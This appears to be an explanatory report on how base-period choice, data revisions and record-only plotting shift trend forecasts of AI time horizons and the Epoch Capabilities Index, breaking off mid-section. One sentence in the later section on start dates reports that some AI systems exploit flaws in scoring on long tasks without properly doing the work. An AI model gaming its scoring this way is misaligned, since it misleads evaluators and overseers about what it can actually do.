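# How the choice of base period and revisions to data affect forecasts of AI capability and deployment

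## How a past trend becomes a forecast of AI

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a past trend. A forecaster takes a quantity that has been measured for several years, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, fits a line to the measurements, and extends it into the future. The result is often a date, such as the year when AI systems will be able to complete a month-long software project.

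The forecast date depends partly on which past years the forecaster fits, the level from which the projection starts, and which edition of the data the forecaster uses. Editions differ because the people who publish AI measurements also correct them. How far does a forecast move when these choices change, and do the corrections push forecasts in a consistent direction or scatter them both ways? Scatter calls for wider error bars, while a consistent push would mean that the forecasts are biased and that forecasters could allow for the bias in advance.

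### From measurements to a date

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the time horizons of leading AI systems released between 2019 and 2025. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and extended the line to 167 hours, about one month of human work. The crossing date, the date on which a projected trend reaches a stated threshold, is around the middle of 2029.

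The logarithm turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. If the horizon takes the same time to climb every such step, the points lie on a straight line, and the time per step is the doubling time. With H₀ for the level at a starting date t₀, and D for the doubling time:

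log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + (t − t₀) / D

A steeper line means a shorter D. To find the crossing date t* for a threshold H*, count the doublings between the starting level and the threshold and multiply by the time each one takes:

t* = t₀ + D × log₂(H* / H₀)

o3, a system that the AI company OpenAI released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. To reach 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 91-fold, which is six and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take just under four years, until early 2029. The central estimate from Kwa and colleagues is a few months later, mainly because they projected from the fitted line and o3 scored above it.

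This arithmetic does not guarantee that the doubling time will stay constant. METR defends the exponential in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of its running results, on the ground that it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, since the data show no slowing, and small differences in data from only the early part of such a curve would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. One of the main contributors to the 2025 study, writing later for METR, thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time would never reach.

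### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. The 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which take a human from a second to thirty hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the times for the 21 tasks that had no human data.

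Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. For each system separately, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a human time t, and the fit gives h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p changes around that point. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

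Each system then contributes one point to a graph, with its release date on one axis and the logarithm of its horizon h on the other. A regression through the points gives the trend, which is a doubling about every seven months for 2019–2025. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every system's horizon together, which shifts the line upwards but barely changes its slope.

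A two-hour horizon is a rough measure of how difficult the tasks in METR's suite can be for a system to complete them. It does not mean that the system can work unattended for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

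The method also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through that easier range from early 2023 to early 2025, so some of the growth measured in those years may be an artifact of measuring difficulty in human time.

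### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers much more than software. The research group Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. A single benchmark cannot carry a long trend: as Epoch AI notes, most of them saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading systems come to score near the maximum and the test no longer tells them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to stitch benchmarks together. They gave every system a capability C, gave every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

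score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the recorded scores at once. What makes this possible is overlap. A system that has taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one ties the two tests together, and through them it ties together systems that never took the same test. Release dates play no part in the fit, so if capability rises steadily over the years, the equation did not put the rise there.

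Since the equation contains only the difference between C and D, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 200 is not twice a score of 100 in any useful sense, so a doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless, and forecasters fit a straight line to the score itself rather than to its logarithm. Ho and colleagues extended such a line three years ahead. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results can shift the scores of old systems that nobody has tested again.

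### Base period, base level and vintage

The base period, or estimation window, is the span of past dates whose data the forecaster uses to estimate the trend. In November 2026 METR published a study of the AI company Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. From the same series, a forecaster whose base period ends in that month will project much slower growth than one whose base period starts then. Quoting a growth rate without its base period causes confusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but Kwa and colleagues reported seven. Four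 is close to METR's later figure for systems released since 2023.

The base level is the value from which the projection starts, often the latest measurement or the figure for a base year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on a forecast Cotra made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the record would be somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the guess to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Projecting from that estimate in February at the same long-run pace gives about 35 hours by the end of the year, and the whole increase over the original trend projection comes from the new starting point.

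An error can also change the estimated level substantially while barely affecting the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

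A revision is a later change to a figure already published for a past date, and a vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. In January 2026, with more tasks and new testing software, METR (2026) raised the figure to 320 minutes. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and by October its data file gave about 4.9 hours, or about 294 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The model itself had not changed. Two forecasters who use the same base period and both start from Opus 4.5 can therefore begin at different levels because they downloaded the data in different months. If the revision also changed the earlier points, their slopes will differ as well.

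### Why AI series are fragile

A capability trend in AI may rest on a dozen data points, whereas economists who study national output can fit a trend to decades of quarterly figures. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024–2025 because it included only seven frontier models (models at the leading edge when they were released). With so few points, one unusual release near the end of the period can change the slope of the trend.

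Old data points are also hard to check, because outsiders can no longer run an AI system on new tasks once the company withdraws it. GPT-3 and the original versions of GPT-3.5 were no longer available for METR's 2025 study, so METR tested the closest substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 systems. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed extensive changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had never been near the frontier. Since then, METR's long-term trend has combined old estimates for the earliest systems with new estimates for the later ones.

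Saturation is another problem, because the logistic curve can locate the point of 50% success only if a system fails some tasks and completes others, and strong systems fail few. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, METR counted 31 that take a human eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

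Estimates this close to the upper limit of a task suite can behave strangely. As an experiment, METR (2026) altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and, according to Newsroom America, adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks raise the limit on what the suite can measure, but adding them also changes the test partway through the series.

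Finally, forecasters usually plot only the systems that set a record when they came out. This suits questions about the best AI available, but it means that measurement error affects which systems are included. A system whose score is too high by luck may enter the series as a record and then keep out a later system that is actually better. A system whose score is too low may never enter. Revising a single score can therefore add a system to the trend or remove one, as well as move a point up or down. Other candidates are missing because they have no score. METR does not promise to test every notable release, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

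## How an error in the base data carries into a long-run projection

A wrong figure in the base data can move a forecast by a few weeks or by several years. The size of the shift depends largely on where the figure falls in the base period and how far ahead the threshold lies, and it can be calculated with simple algebra. The same algebra can also be used to distinguish errors that scatter forecasts from errors that push them all in one direction.

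### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

Take the crossing-date formula, t* = t₀ + D × log₂(H* / H₀), and suppose that the recorded starting level is k times the true one. Dividing by kH₀ instead of H₀ subtracts log₂ k from the number of doublings still to go. With the doubling time D held fixed, the crossing date comes out too early by

Δt* = D × log₂ k

The threshold H* cancels out, so a starting level that is double the true value brings the forecast forward by one doubling time, whether the threshold is a week of work or a century of it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of its time-horizon study, relies on this when it argues that the forecasts are fairly robust to measurement error. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which moves an arrival date by only about two years if each doubling takes seven months. But two years is half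 the length of a four-year forecast. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, so starting from one end rather than the other moves every later crossing date by about 25 months.

An error in the growth rate, unlike one in the starting level, shifts the crossing date more the further away the threshold is. If N doublings remain and each takes D months, the wait is N × D months, so an error of ΔD in the doubling time moves the date by N × ΔD. Using six months instead of seven brings the date forward by six and a half months if the threshold is six and a half doublings away, and by 20 months if it is 20 doublings away. If the true doubling time is seven months, a twofold error in the starting level shifts the date by seven months, so a one-month error in the doubling time matters more once the threshold is more than seven doublings away. For a system with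 a one-hour horizon, seven doublings leads to a horizon of 128 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work.

When METR fit only its data from 2024 and 2025, the faster growth rate brought its forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. This change of base period moved the date further than a tenfold error in every measurement would have.

### The pull of one figure on a fitted line

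Forecasters usually take the level and the growth rate from the same fitted line, so one wrong figure disturbs both. The standard method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data. For n observations with values yᵢ at dates xᵢ, its slope is

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Sxx

where x̄ is the mean date and Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from that mean. The line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), the average date and average value, so its height at a future date x* is ȳ + b(x* − x̄). Substituting for b and collecting the terms in each yᵢ turns the forecast into a weighted sum of the recorded values, Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights

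wᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(x* − x̄) / Sxx

The 1/n term is the observation's effect on the average height of the line. The other term is its effect on the slope, which grows in size the further the observation is from the middle of the base period and the further ahead the forecast reaches. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so that its base-2 logarithms in years 0 to 4 are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The fitted line reaches a threshold of 10,000, whose base-2 logarithm is 13.29, at year 6.64. The mean year, x̄, is 2 and the sum of squared deviations from it, Sxx, is 10, so the forecast for year 6.64 gives the five observations weights of −0.73, −0.26, 0.20, 0.66 and 1.13.

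Doubling only the last value moves the crossing to 6.13, about six months earlier. Halving only the middle value moves it to 6.74, about five weeks later. Both shifts are in the expected direction. Halving only the first value, however, moves the crossing to 6.31, four months earlier, even though this change also lowers a value.

Lowering an early figure has two opposite effects. It lowers the average, here by 0.2 of a doubling, which shifts the whole line down. It also tilts the line about its middle, at year 2, because a quantity that started lower and still reached the same level must have grown faster. The slope rises from 2 doublings a year to 2.2, which adds 0.2 of a doubling for every year after year 2. The two effects cancel at year 3, still inside the base period, and the tilt has the larger effect at every later date. By year 6.64 the new line is 0.73 of a doubling above the old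 one, and at 2.2 doublings a year it reaches the threshold a third of a year sooner.

The effect of an error in the first value grows with the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is a million instead of 10,000, halving the first value brings the crossing forward by nearly eight months. The middle value doesn't affect the slope, so halving it delays the crossing by the same five weeks for any threshold. When the dates are evenly spaced, roughly the first third of the observations have negative weights in a forecast for the end of the base period, as does the whole first half in very distant forecasts.

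The oldest AI systems matter more to a long-range forecast than their modest scores suggest, and they are hard to retest. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of time horizons when AI systems must answer without first reasoning in writing, found a doubling time of 373 days. Leaving out the early system GPT-3.5 lengthened the doubling time substantially, which means that GPT-3.5 lay below the line through the others. The error bars also widened enough to include the original estimate, so the trend held but was much less precise.

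### Starting from the last observation

A forecaster can instead begin at the latest measurement and add growth at the average past rate. If the base period contains m yearly steps, the average step is the sum of all the changes divided by m. Every middle value enters that sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last values remain, and the forecast T years ahead is

y_last + (T / m)(y_last − y_first)

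The last observation has a weight of 1 + T/m, and the first has a weight of −T/m. The table applies both methods to the five-point example.

| Change to the data | Crossing year, fitted line | Crossing year, from the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| First value halved | 6.31 | 6.35 |
| Middle value halved | 6.74 | 6.64 |
| Last value doubled | 6.13 | 5.91 |
| Last value halved | 7.27 | 7.59 |
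| All values halved | 7.14 | 7.14 |

Starting a projection from the last observation removes any error in the middle of the record but increases exposure to error at the end. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the last observation is off the trend line. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) works through the two pure cases. In a trend-stationary series, departures from the line are temporary, and the next value is as likely to be above the line as below it. In a difference-stationary series, such as a random walk with a steady upward drift, each shock is permanent and later values build on it.

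If departures from the trend are temporary, a forecast from the last observation carries that observation's full departure into every future date. This doubles the expected squared error, even when the growth rate is known exactly. If shocks are permanent, the fitted line is less accurate because it projects from a level the series has already left. For forecasts far beyond a base period of fixed length, its expected squared error is about 1.2 times that of a forecast from the last observation. For forecasts one step ahead, with 200 past observations, the ratio is around 28.

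Measurement error is mostly temporary, because a lucky test result for one system does not carry over to the next. A real advance in training methods is closer to permanent. An unusually long time horizon probably reflects both, and a forecaster with a dozen data points is unlikely to be able to tell how much each contributed.

The choice also affects how certain a growth rate appears. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 periods that grew by 2.5% a period. When the shocks were permanent, the usual formula gave a standard error for the fitted line's slope that was about 12 times too small. When the shocks were temporary, the other method's formula gave a standard error about 10 times too large. A narrow error bar on a doubling time from a regression line therefore depends on an assumption about the shocks that the regression does not test. For UK national income from 1870 to 1993,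 the fitted line forecast better than the other method 75 and 100 years ahead but worse 25 and 50 years ahead, and its prediction intervals were generally too narrow.

### How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a forecasting method on the case of permanent shocks and tested it on the costs of real technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster does not know μ and uses the average of the last m yearly changes, μ̂. After T years the forecast error is

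T(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of T new shocks)

An average of m independent changes has variance σ²/m. Multiplying the error in the drift by T multiplies its variance by T², which gives σ²T²/m. The new shocks contribute σ²T. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

error variance = σ² (T + T²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly, while the second comes entirely from estimating it. They are equal when T = m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the base period. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 cover six years, so if time horizons followed this model, error in the estimated growth rate would account for half of the error variance in a forecast six years ahead and most of it in longer forecasts. With five past steps and a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, so the typical error is ten times a typical yearly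 shock. With 16 past steps, the bracket is 20 + 25 = 45, and the typical error is just under seven times a typical yearly shock.

In practice σ is also unknown and has to be estimated from the same m changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and about 1.15 for m = 16.

Squared growth in the horizon is not peculiar to random walks. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that once the forecaster has to estimate the trend, the error variance grows with the square of the horizon for fitted trend lines as well. For a line through m points with temporary departures of variance s², Clements and Hendry give approximately

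s² (1 + 4/m + 12T/m² + 12T²/m³)

The last term here depends on the cube of the base period's length, so extra years of data reduce the error much faster than in the random walk. This holds only if a single straight trend ran through all those years.

Farmer and Lafond tested whether their formula described actual errors by making hindcasts, in which they forecast from the data up to a past date and compared the result with what happened. They used 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, dozens of industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They based each forecast on five past changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

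Squared errors grew with the horizon in roughly the predicted proportion but were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to momentum, where a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another, and a version of the model with correlated shocks fitted the errors well. Errors fell as the base period lengthened from 4 to 16 past changes, about as they should if growth rates are stable, and the longest window available was the best. Some series had breaks in trend, but these were too small or too rare to reverse this result. Beyond about 11 years ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few series are long enough to test this.

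These hindcasts probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster working partway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. Yearly costs of a standard product are also cleaner data than the scores of whichever AI systems a laboratory chose to test. The way errors grow with the forecast horizon probably applies to AI better than their size does.

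METR argues that a steep trend makes forecast dates robust, because a given error in a level shifts the date less when growth is fast. This holds for measurement errors, but a steep trend offers less protection against irregular progress. In Farmer and Lafond's data, yearly shocks were larger for faster-improving technologies, nearly in proportion to the rate of improvement, so they caused delays of similar length for fast and slow technologies.

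Comparing two extrapolation methods does not reveal errors in the base data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on time against forecasts based on Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Even well-tested methods produce wide ranges. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for the energy solar panels will supply in 2050.

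### When revisions bias a projection

A forecast from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the data, with weights that depend only on the dates, so its average error is the same weighted sum of the average errors in the data. If the logarithm of each figure is right on average, so are the slope and the line's projected value at any date. Revisions that remove errors averaging zero will raise some forecasts and lower others, with no general tendency in either direction.

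That result applies to the slope and the projected level, but not to the doubling time, which is one divided by the slope. Suppose the true slope is 2 doublings a year and the estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. The estimated doubling time is then either 8 or 4.8 months, which averages to 6.4 months, while the true value is 6. In the five-point example, the delay in the crossing from halving the last value is longer than the advance from doubling it. Noise therefore makes late errors larger than early ones, so the average of many possible crossing dates is too late even when the median is about right.

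Published intervals extend further above the estimate than below it. *Think Fast* gives an interval of 167 to 691 days around its estimate of 373. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, estimates a doubling time of 14.6 months for one of its measures, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8. The upper end is about 15 months from the estimate, and the lower end is about six.

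The errors also have to average zero in logarithms, which isn't guaranteed by their averaging zero in ordinary units. For example, a figure that is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low is, in logarithms, 0.2 of a doubling too low on average. If this bias is the same at all dates, it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the early measurements are rougher, it lowers the early end more and makes growth look too fast.

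#### A base year at a peak or trough

A starting point biases a forecast when someone picks it for its value. If the last observation is one doubling above the trend and the forecaster knows the true growth rate, the forecast is one doubling time too early for every threshold. If the forecaster also estimates the growth rate from the first and last observations, the peak raises that estimate too, and in the five-point example the forecast crossing is almost nine months early instead of six. A trough at the beginning of the base period also makes the forecast too early, because it exaggerates the growth since then.

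A base year set by the calendar will sometimes fall on a peak and sometimes on a trough, so the errors average out over many forecasts. But a forecaster who makes a new projection whenever a striking result appears tends to start too high, because striking results are more often above the trend than below it. Updating less often, or starting from the fitted trend line, reduces the problem.

#### Errors that differ between old and new systems

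An error that multiplies every figure by the same amount does not change the fitted growth rate. If the error changes with the date of the system, the fitted growth rate includes the error's own trend. For example, if the overestimate for new systems relative to old ones grows by half a doubling each year, the fitted growth rate is half a doubling a year too fast, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct it.

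Correcting only the recent figures can move a forecast further than correcting all of them, and METR's long-term trend mixes old and new estimates in this way. In the five-point example, doubling all five values brings the crossing forward by six months. Doubling only the last two brings it forward by more than nine months, because this steepens the line as well as raising it.

One check is to take the systems measured under both versions of a test and fit

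log₂(new figure) = α + β × log₂(old figure)

If β is 1, the revision multiplied every figure by the same amount, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If β is above 1, the gaps between systems widened, and the measured growth rate rises by a factor of β. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) applied this method to seven systems measured on both METR's original and enlarged task suites and found β = 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If taken at face value, that would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months. However, the sample is small, the interval barely excludes 1, and the method treats the old figures as exact. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would require about 31 systems measured on both suites.

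The scale used to measure capability can distort a trend's slope even when nobody revises the data. METR counts an advance from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon as almost two doublings, but the advance may be quite small, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length in that range. A base period that falls mainly in that range will have too steep a slope, unlike one that starts after it. The newest systems' horizons depend on long tasks for which METR mostly had to estimate human times. Errors in those estimates barely affect the older systems. Measures of older technologies have similar problems. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from its discrete predecessor, although a cost series counts each as one unit.

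#### Plotting only the record-setters

Record scores can be too high even when each system's score is right on average, because a lucky score is more likely to become a record. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on leaderboards, which rank AI systems by their benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and they estimate that luck inflated this score by 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than the estimated inflation.

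The correction was checked by using half of the tasks in each benchmark to choose a leader and the other half to score it again. It reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The same kind of error arises when a developer tries several configurations of one system and publishes the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias in the scores developers would report this way.

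If luck inflates every record by the same factor, k, the trend line moves up but its slope doesn't change, and the projected crossing date is too early by D × log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. If the inflation has grown over time, the slope is also too steep. There are two reasons to suspect that it has grown. Estimates for the leading systems rest increasingly on the few longest tasks in a suite, and Xu and colleagues show that, among closely matched systems, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a quarter as many tasks doubles the bias. More systems also now compete for each record. Nobody has measured how much this affects the time-horizon trend.

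Because of the winner's curse, retesting record-setting models on fresh tasks should lower their scores on average. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose when METR revised it in January 2026, but METR had changed both the tasks and the testing software, and either change could have outweighed a drop from the winner's curse.

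## The time-horizon trend fitted from different start dates

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double depends on the year in which the fit starts. In January 2026, METR published estimates from its enlarged task suite, with a doubling time of 196 days for systems released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Each fit ends with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

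These figures are based on very few systems. The fit from 2023 uses 11 frontier models. The fit from 2024 uses nine, because it excludes two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The fit from 2019 uses 14, because METR added its older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the 11.

Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 55%, compared with changes of under 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Later start years also gave shorter doubling times before the January revision, when the same three years produced 196, 165 and 109 days on METR's original task suite.

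METR's error bars do not cover the choice of start date. The 95% interval for the fit from 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the 196-day estimate. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts at them, so it reflects how much the doubling time might change with different tasks but the same systems.

### A month of work, projected three ways

As an illustration, take the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as the base level and a work-month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, as the threshold. The number of doublings needed is

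log₂(10,020 / 320) = 4.97

Multiplying the number of doublings by each doubling time gives the time from November 2025 to the threshold. The table's last column uses a threshold five doublings higher, at 5,344 hours, or 32 work-months.

| Base period starts in | Systems | Doubling time | Wait until 167 hours | Wait until 5,344 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 196 days | 976 days (July 2028) | 1,959 days (April 2031) |
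| 2023 | 11 | 131 days | 650 days (September 2027) | 1,304 days (June 2029) |
| 2024 | 9 | 89 days | 440 days (February 2027) | 883 days (April 2028) |

The earliest and latest projected dates for the work-month threshold are 536 days apart, or about a year and a half. For the further threshold, the gap is 1,076 days, about twice as long. All three projections start from the same level, so the gap comes entirely from their different growth rates, and it widens by 108 days with each doubling of the time horizon.

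By early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the three projections had reached about 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate for the new model was 12 hours, above all three projections, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR on these figures: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

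The measurement for Opus 4.6 is noisy, but it is still hard to reconcile with METR's original trend line, which Kwa and colleagues fitted in 2025. That line reaches 167 hours around the middle of 2029. Counting back at seven months per doubling puts it at only about three hours in February 2026, below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

The strongest models have since exceeded the range that METR's January suite can measure, so later comparisons have to be indirect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three projections reached about 19, 37 and 93 hours by November 2026, and only the 37-hour projection, which uses data starting in 2023,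 falls within Todd's range. This is modest support for the 2023 start date, because Todd's conversion assumes that each point on the index still corresponds to the same increase in time horizon as it did for older models.

A forecast from a much shorter base period would have been far too high. After METR added Opus 4.6 to its data, *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) fitted the last six months alone and found a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 900 hours by mid-November, more than 20 times Todd's estimate. The newsletter's fit from 2024 gave a doubling time of about 100 days, longer than METR's 89. Adding Opus 4.6, which was above the trend, should have shortened the doubling time, so the two fits must also differ in their choice of systems or in method.

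The fit from 2023 has been steadier. Its doubling time fell from 131 days to about 123 when METR added Opus 4.6, and according to Metavert it was about 129 in October, after METR corrected its curve fitting. Metavert also reports a problem that could make recent growth look too fast. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, because some systems exploit flaws in the scoring without properly doing the work. Only the newest systems succeed at many tasks of that length, so these false successes raise the end of the trend more than the beginning.

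### Reasons for a long or a short period

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that o3, the newest system in their data, lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and they thought growth might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. They still based their main forecast on 2019–2025 data, which gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI could complete month-long tasks. They had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend, which gave a 50% probability of a date in late 2026 or 2027.

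METR checked whether the recent trend could reproduce the older one. Without the shortest tasks, which it had designed for early systems, growth in 2023–2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period, and METR judged the two trends to be in agreement. In its January 2026 figures, growth since 2023 is 50% faster than growth since 2019, so agreement between the trends is now a weaker argument for pooling all the years.

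Trends fitted to short periods also vary more with the choice of test. For systems from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They attributed part of the difference to SWE-bench's estimates of how long each problem takes a human. Its annotators assumed an engineer already familiar with the code, so their estimates for the easiest problems were shorter than the times METR's contractors took. This lowers the horizons of weaker systems and makes the trend too steep.

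#### How much the extra years add

A longer base period makes the fitted growth rate more precise, by an amount that can be calculated from the release dates. The standard error of a fitted slope is s / √Sxx, where s is the typical scatter of the points about the line and Sxx, as before, measures how widely the dates are spread. With dates in years, Sxx is about 52 for the systems since 2019, 6 for those since 2023 and 2 for those since 2024. If the scatter is the same throughout, the growth rate fitted from 2023 is about three times as uncertain as the one fitted from 2019, and the one fitted from 2024 is about five times as uncertain. Long base periods also performed better in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of older technologies.

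Choosing the long period adds only three systems, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they have most of the influence over the slope. They account for nearly three-quarters of Sxx, the sum of squared deviations of release dates from their mean.

The earliest models are the least comparable with the rest. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and METR could measure it only with single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Success rates drop abruptly between these tasks and the ones that take over a minute, which come from different collections. The same graph includes a model that picks the right file name from a list of four and an agent that spends hours repairing a program, but it isn't obvious that the same kind of progress connects them.

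#### Whether the process changed

The main argument for a short base period is that companies have changed how they improve AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon adopted the approach. If this training raised the growth rate, a line fitted from 2019 averages the old rate with the new one, and adding more early data would make the forecast worse.

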